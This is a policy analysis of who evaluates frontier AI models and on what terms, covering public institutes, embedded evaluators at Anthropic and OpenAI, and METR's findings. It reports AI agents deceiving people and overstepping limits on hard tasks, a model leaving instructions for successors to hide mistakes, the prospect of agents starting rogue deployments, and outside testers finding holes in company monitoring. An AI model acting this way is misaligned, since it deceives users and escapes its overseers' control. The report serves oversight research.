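Whatever form public evaluation takes, the power to stop a release matters as much as the choice of tester. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A government could then weaken oversight most easily by understaffing the agency.

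### What public institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's methods during roughly its first year. Staff start from a route to harm, such as an attack on a power station. They work out which steps a model might make easier, and then design tests for those steps. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, they write prompts that reflect the gaps in such a person's knowledge.

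Doing this well often requires secret information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. The institute sees its ability to use such information in its tests as an advantage of state-backed evaluators. A government could share some of it with private evaluators by giving their staff security clearance, but the government would then decide who received clearance and what they could publish.

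The institute also described three tiers of testing. The first is automated and takes a week or two, including checks and reporting. If it reveals a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand and looking for new ways around its safeguards. The most serious cases go to outside experts and can include trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model. This can take several more weeks. The institute called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not allow enough time for all three.

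CEPA reports that the institute's tests of GPT-5 found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. This is good evidence that a public institute can make a model safer when the developer cooperates, but OpenAI could have ignored the findings.

American practice is similar, with more emphasis on secrecy. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part,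 and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. A private evaluator can get a model without safeguards if the developer agrees, but it would need the government's help to test one against classified information.

A regulator would also find it hard to justify blocking a model. The UK institute thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. It had begun to define thresholds, specific abilities that should trigger action, but a regulator that forbids a release must be able to defend its threshold in court. The regulator would also need to know that the test had drawn out the model's full ability, and the institute said it had "a long way to go" on that.

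### Access by agreement

The British and American institutes have no statutory right to demand a model, so they have done all this work by agreement. CEPA names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that have recently given the UK institute access to models before release. It says they trust the institute partly because it hired staff early on from leading laboratories.

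CAISI's predecessor announced the first two American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A presidential order in June called for a wider system of government testing before release, but that system is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

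The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests, but it did not release the document or say what the tests would measure or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Voters cannot judge a standard without reading it, so in this respect a private evaluator that publishes its methods and results is more accountable to the public than the American government has been.

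Supporters of public leadership can fairly reply that voluntary access is a reason to give institutes legal powers, as the EU has done with its AI Office. But because the British and American institutes have relied on voluntary access, their achievements are weak evidence of how compulsory testing would work. Developers currently have some reason to be helpful, since they want the institutes' expertise and good opinion. They might disclose less to an agency that could use what it learned to block a product.

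Even without a statute, a large state can put pressure on a company. The US government buys AI services and controls exports, so an American developer would hesitate to refuse it access to a model. Most other governments have much less to bargain with.

### Changes of government and accidents in testing

CAISI's recent history is the best evidence against relying on one national institute. According to a November Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

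The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee costs $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. The article gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not easily detect one while the centre publishes nothing.

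President Trump has also put the director of national intelligence in charge of his new task force on AI. Toh worries that treating model safety as a security matter will bring secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secret information may improve an institute's tests, but it also gives a government an excuse to withhold the results.

The White House has asked companies to organise much of the checking themselves. The signatories of its September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what role government testing has if companies are also building internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

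Government testing can go wrong. In July 2026, testing by the UK AI Security Institute led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The incident shows that a public institute needs someone else to check its precautions. It does not show that governments are worse at this work, since private evaluators have also had failures. Aviation offers a model, since in the United States a separate board investigates crashes and can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration.

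### The comparison with bank examiners

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk staff (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they affect the public (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The two arrangements differ in most of the ways that matter to the case for public authority.

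| | Resident examiners in large American banks | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Anthropic's consent |
| Access | All the bank's affairs, with power to question staff under oath | Similar to internal risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
| Numbers | About 110 officials from two agencies at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | Six |
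| Tenure | Continuous supervision; lead examiners usually move on after about five years | No legal right to remain |
| Sanctions | Their agencies can issue binding orders, fine the bank and remove executives | None beyond publishing criticism |
| Publication | Findings about individual banks are confidential | METR publishes without prior approval, subject to limited redactions |

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he is right that they will have to leave a good deal unread. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

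Even a large team of examiners can fail. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office, some of whose staff worked in London. According to press reports at the time, none of the resident examiners were stationed in that office. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

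Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it finds, and it can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified as long as it does not reveal the contents. Secrecy makes sense in banking because a bad report could start a run on the bank and the regulator can order repairs in private. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it puts pressure on the company mainly by publishing. A public agency with embedded staff could combine the examiners' legal powers with METR's freedom to publish. Legislators would have to write that freedom into the agency's mandate, because bank supervisors usually keep their findings secret.

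### The comparison with the atomic agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the usual model for an international inspectorate. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and samples. If they cannot account for some of the material, or a country obstructs them, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

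Countries have accepted the agency's inspections in binding agreements, and its inspectors work for an organisation that belongs to no single country. No AI evaluator has either advantage. A government that distrusts American companies and officials might believe the agency's inspectors.

The first problem with the comparison to the IAEA is that AI models are harder to assess and track than nuclear material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors from rival countries can agree on what a container weighs. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a model gives a terrorist meaningful help. Plutonium is also difficult to make and move, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them onto a few drives. Once a developer publishes those parameters, no inspector can account for every copy.

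Specialised chips are a closer equivalent to plutonium, because training a frontier model takes many of them and few companies can make them. An inspectorate could count the chips in large data centres and ask what they are used for. But the same chips also run ordinary services, so inspectors would have to examine the computing work itself, which companies and armed forces guard closely.

Undeclared work is a problem for nuclear inspectors too. They visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but did not discover its secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency later obtained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to an Additional Protocol. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate would depend on governments' consent in the same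 way, and it would have less time to react. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, but the treaty that made inspection nearly universal took effect only in 1970.

Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may one day resemble nuclear material that could be used in a weapon, and that they would then need stricter rules than aircraft do. For now he prefers the comparison with aviation, partly because he does not want to write rules for dangers that have not yet emerged. But if an international body takes years to negotiate, those dangers could emerge before it exists.

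The hardest problem with using nuclear inspection as a model for AI is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats the leading nuclear powers differently from everyone else. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and IAEA inspectors see only the civilian sites those countries offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. Other countries accepted nuclear inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A similar bargain over AI would appeal most to countries that want access to advanced models but have none of their own to inspect.

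## What access developers give evaluators, and on what terms

Outsiders can look inside a frontier developer only on terms the company accepts, unless the European Commission uses its new powers or until an international inspectorate exists. People who want private evaluators to lead believe those terms can become good enough. Advocates of industry forums would leave more of the decision to the developer, while advocates of public authority expect a company to withhold whatever could hurt it most. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 are the most detailed evidence so far on who is right.

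### Model, information, time and staff

An evaluator's access can range from a login to a desk in the company's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how long the work may last.

Evaluators with black-box access send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The developer may also supply a version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such tests are good at revealing dangers but much weaker at ruling them out. If a tester makes a harmful request 300 times and the model refuses every time, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model would comply less than about 1 per cent of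 the time. That could still mean thousands of harmful answers if users made the same request a million times, and a different wording might work more often.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see the probabilities from which the model picks each word and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The probabilities show how close the model came to giving a different answer. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it better shows the most the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. White-box access lets evaluators watch and alter the model's internal states as it runs, and test its safety filters separately. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed.

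A company might tell evaluators about its training data, how it sets the model up for users, its own test results and its safeguards. A cautious company may answer only yes or no, as OpenAI once did when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A more open company hands over full reports and transcripts. The evaluator can then check whether staff tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

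Training records can also reveal things that are hard to see in the finished model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An outsider with a week's access to the released model could easily have missed this.

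Evaluators got roughly a week to test a model in 2025, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less. But during a long evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Hashim reports that the UK institute could not properly test the final version to confirm this.

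Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining model access and information, and match them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code. They also describe when each level might be suitable. The methods available at each level determine how much an evaluation that finds no problems would rule out.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suffice | What a clean result largely rules out |
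|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and models that pose little risk | Dangers that skilled prompting would reveal in the time allowed |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a large jump in ability | Abilities that safety training hides and fine-tuning would bring back |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result | Many hidden behaviours that no prompt happened to trigger |

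An evaluator with AL3 access would know a great deal about one model but might still know little about the company. Talking to staff helps, because they know which tests the company dropped, which warnings managers ignored and how colleagues use models that the public never sees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper with Charnock again as first author, argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. The paper recommends that embedded evaluators start with how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended. It also recommends continuous work and a detailed public report at least every quarter.

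### Why developers hold back

Deeper access creates security risks. A skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and someone with white-box access might reconstruct some of its parameters. Attackers can use knowledge of how a safety filter fails, and evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies also have to spend staff time supervising visiting evaluators.

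Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary precautions can probably contain most of these risks. A developer can keep the model's parameters on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, and require them to read sensitive documents on site. Embedded evaluators already work largely this way, on the company's premises and machines, so fear of stolen files is a weaker reason to refuse them than to refuse remote evaluators.

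The companies still worry about what embedded evaluators will remember when they leave. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The field has few experts, and the ban would limit how many companies they could evaluate at once. The observers would do more harm to the evaluation, because few employees will describe a safety problem candidly in front of a colleague sent by management to watch.

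### From confidentiality agreements to public pledges

Evaluators began with very few rights. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement, and says that nobody should call it an audit. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model's safety or add evidence to them, which means the evaluator starts from what the company has chosen to claim.

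By June 2026 METR could see more, but OpenAI still controlled what METR published. METR (2026) lists what it received for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. All of this model access counts as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers could at least discount the findings.

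METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack that summer. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reports. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

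OpenAI removed non-public information from the two organisations' report, and the organisations changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. A company can therefore influence a report without using any right of approval.

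The September pledges seemed to offer evaluators much better terms. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give them access like an employee's. Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, but added that company and assessor should agree on scope and access before testing begins. That condition is important because an assessor with an agreed scope may have to negotiate before asking about something alarming, whereas an employee can usually just ask a colleague.

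Evaluators tried to settle the details soon after the promises were made. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the idea might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings when making decisions. Under Apollo's proposal, the developer claims that its system is safe in some specific respect, and the evaluator looks for evidence that would confirm or refute the claim.

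### The dispute over publication rights

In early October, the companies and the evaluators were still arguing over who would control the evaluators' reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

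Both companies objected to this account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It routinely removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

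The anonymous sources may have been on one side of the negotiation, but the companies' own answers show why evaluators were worried. The design choices that a company most wants to hide from rivals can be the ones an evaluator needs in order to explain why a model is dangerous. For example, a company might change its training method and find that its models start to conceal their reasoning. If it withheld the method as a trade secret, a reader would learn that something had gone wrong but could not judge whether the problem was likely to return.

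Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that control over access gives developers leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and open reporting of redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and a three-tier system, which Reuters describes as still under development.

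1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and may publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Reuters names nobody in this tier.
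3. The third tier combines access like an employee's with similar publication rights. METR is so far the only member.

Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic had announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When the October announcement gave METR the deepest access, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

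UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That encouragement may be as valuable as the access to internal systems, because employees can answer questions without worrying that they will get into trouble.

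Anthropic can easily defend withholding customer data from METR. Withholding legally privileged material could be more of a problem after an accident, because a company's frankest account of what happened may be the one it gives its lawyers. The most important omission is probably the details of model architecture. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor, and METR might see the effect but be unable to report the cause.

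If METR publicly disputes a redaction, readers learn that it disagrees with Anthropic but cannot judge who is right. METR can still publish its conclusion over Anthropic's objections, which it could not do in its June work for OpenAI. METR also promised to describe the scope and limits of its work in its report, according to a later version of the story, Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

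SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so if it publishes a favourable review, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights once the current review is finished. Such a trial period is harder to justify for SecureBio than for a firm Anthropic has never worked with, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Its subject, biological weapons, is also among the most serious.

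### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which develops methods for studying the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged losses of control. OpenAI said the pilots also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

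OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, but the terms differ between assessors.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan, which follows the claim-based method the company proposed in September. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards, whether hard tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. It will publish one report on the first question and another on the other three.

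For this work, Apollo can query versions of a model saved at different points in training, and it will see relevant code, data and training results. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. OpenAI may also remove evidence from the reports, but Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the case for its conclusions.

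Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so Transluce's report is unlikely to appear before mid-January 2027. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes the conditions in more detail than most such announcements. The team will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and will read selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same, outsiders could compare how open different companies are.

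Under the same agreement, Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee. The committee may well act on the findings, but a foreign government will usually see only the public report, which may omit the company's most capable models.

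METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well, and it sometimes learns to cheat. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

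Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will examine models' internals during training and help fix unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

| Term | September pledges | METR's October proposals | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
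|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Code and infrastructure, as for an employee who studies similar questions | Close to that of internal risk staff, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and documents, which vary by assessor |
| Talking to staff | Implied by access like an employee's | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo speaks to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
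| Publication | Amodei: no editorial control over key findings. OpenAI: editorial independence | Prompt | No approval needed | Apollo and Transluce control their conclusions; Transluce publishes nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | OpenAI: companies may protect sensitive information | Evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect |

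### Where the pilots fall short of the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an "employee-level" user. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack channels, where employees discuss their work. Without those channels, evaluators have to know what to ask for and can miss problems that nobody thought to mention.

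Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and gives each assessor different terms. Screening visitors for security and conflicts of interest is normal, and four assessors with different questions will need different material. The objection is strongest where OpenAI alone decides what an assessor needs, as it does when Transluce asks for more access.

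Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine model behaviour and the quality of tests and monitoring, which are important, but OpenAI could pass all four assessments even if it had overruled its own safety staff before a release. He is still glad the pilots are happening, since no law required them, and he considers the assessors credible.

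OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Both statements may be accurate, since Apollo's right to query a model at several stages of training goes well beyond what METR had in June, and Transluce expects a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, early in 2027. But in September, when the standards were no more developed than in November, Altman had promised access like an employee's.

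Anthropic's example makes it harder to argue that full access was impractical. Anthropic has similar trade secrets and similar fears about rivals, yet a month earlier it had given METR nearly the same access as its own staff. OpenAI could reasonably reply that Anthropic had done this for only one organisation and that it was too soon to know how well the arrangement worked.

### What employees can tell evaluators

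The rules about talking to OpenAI staff may be the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. An employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge would therefore be unwise to go to Apollo.

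If an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, perhaps in the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, and most auditors would want written evidence anyway. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what its employees have been saying, and in a small team it could probably guess who said it. METR's proposal for private interviews would avoid this.

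In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but he thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

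The researchers argue that the terms of the November pilots make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and that these terms retreat from Altman's promise. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He says "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why they were having such conversations at all, given what Altman had already promised.

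People who have just lost their jobs may judge a former employer harshly, and a company must be able to enforce confidentiality. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the three former employees broke a reasonable rule. Current OpenAI staff cannot easily tell either, so it is safest for them to say less to evaluators. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of what staff may always discuss with an approved evaluator.

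### Google, Meta, xAI and developers outside the United States

Less is public about the terms other developers offer. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. So by early 2026 all four were willing to show an outsider models they had not released, at least for a month and in a joint exercise where none of them stood out.

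xAI has also given METR access to its models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord, which includes independent evaluation, but the one-page text does not explain how evaluators should carry it out. A signatory could presumably satisfy it with a far shallower review than METR's work at Anthropic.

Outside the United States, Mistral and Cohere promised in the Paris call to allow some independent testing, without specifying how deep it would go. Some of the best-known foreign developers, including Mistral and China's DeepSeek, also publish the parameters of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune such a model, examine its internal states and take as long as they like. An evaluator in Nairobi or Seoul can study a published DeepSeek model more closely than METR could study GPT-5.6 Sol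 in June. But that access begins only after release, when nobody can recall the model, and it excludes the company's training data, its internal tests and any stronger models it has not released.

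## What outside evaluations have established so far

Access is worth fighting for only if evaluators find something that a company had missed or would have kept to itself, and if somebody then acts on it. METR offers the best test, because it has examined several rival developers and has reviewed one of them repeatedly. Since October 2025 it has corrected some of what developers claim about their models and has put some unwelcome facts on record. It is much harder to name a model that a company built or released differently because of METR. (The UK AI Security Institute can name one, GPT-5, but it is a public body.)

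### Four rivals in one assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, examines whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies let these agents write code and run experiments on company systems.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their best internal models and described what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR added results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also studied past incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately.

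METR sorted this evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour, though its quality varied.

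METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from a company looking for it, or keep it running through a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

No single company could have published METR's assessment of four companies' models, because rivals do not show each other their unreleased models. METR also needed private technical information to establish that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, which is why monitors that read the written reasoning are likely to work. METR's clearest discoveries of things the companies did not know probably came from separate exercises. Its staff spent weeks attacking the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and, METR reports, found new vulnerabilities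 in both.

METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so a company with embarrassing results could have left unnoticed. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that it rarely contested them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so a government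 cannot use the report to find out which of the four is the most careful.

Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April about how they use AI tools at work. METR's progress report lists its survey research separately from the Frontier Risk Report, which is a reason not to treat the answers as evidence from inside the four companies. METR tentatively planned a second round of the company assessments for late 2026.

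### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The most critical is *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and inferred from this that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, including dangerous ones.

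The model had already done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR found several faults in it:

- The lowest probability on offer, for the question of whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, was "less than 50 per cent". An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent and one who thought it was close to zero would have ticked the same box.
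- Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. A table heading asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify their answers, but not to the people whose answers implied little risk.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.

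METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that a model could speed up AI development enormously without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment and analysing every result while people chose the direction of research. Its own trials with software developers had led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Although Anthropic's conclusion was correct, its method could easily fail for a stronger model.

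Anthropic cooperated by supplying extra material, including the fact about the missing answer, and METR expected the company to correct its report. METR published one review of the original text and another that assumed the correction. Anthropic could have vetoed both but removed nothing from either. METR found that the company had described its own evidence too favourably. Anthropic could have known everything METR found here, but the public learned of the problem only because an outsider had asked for the details.

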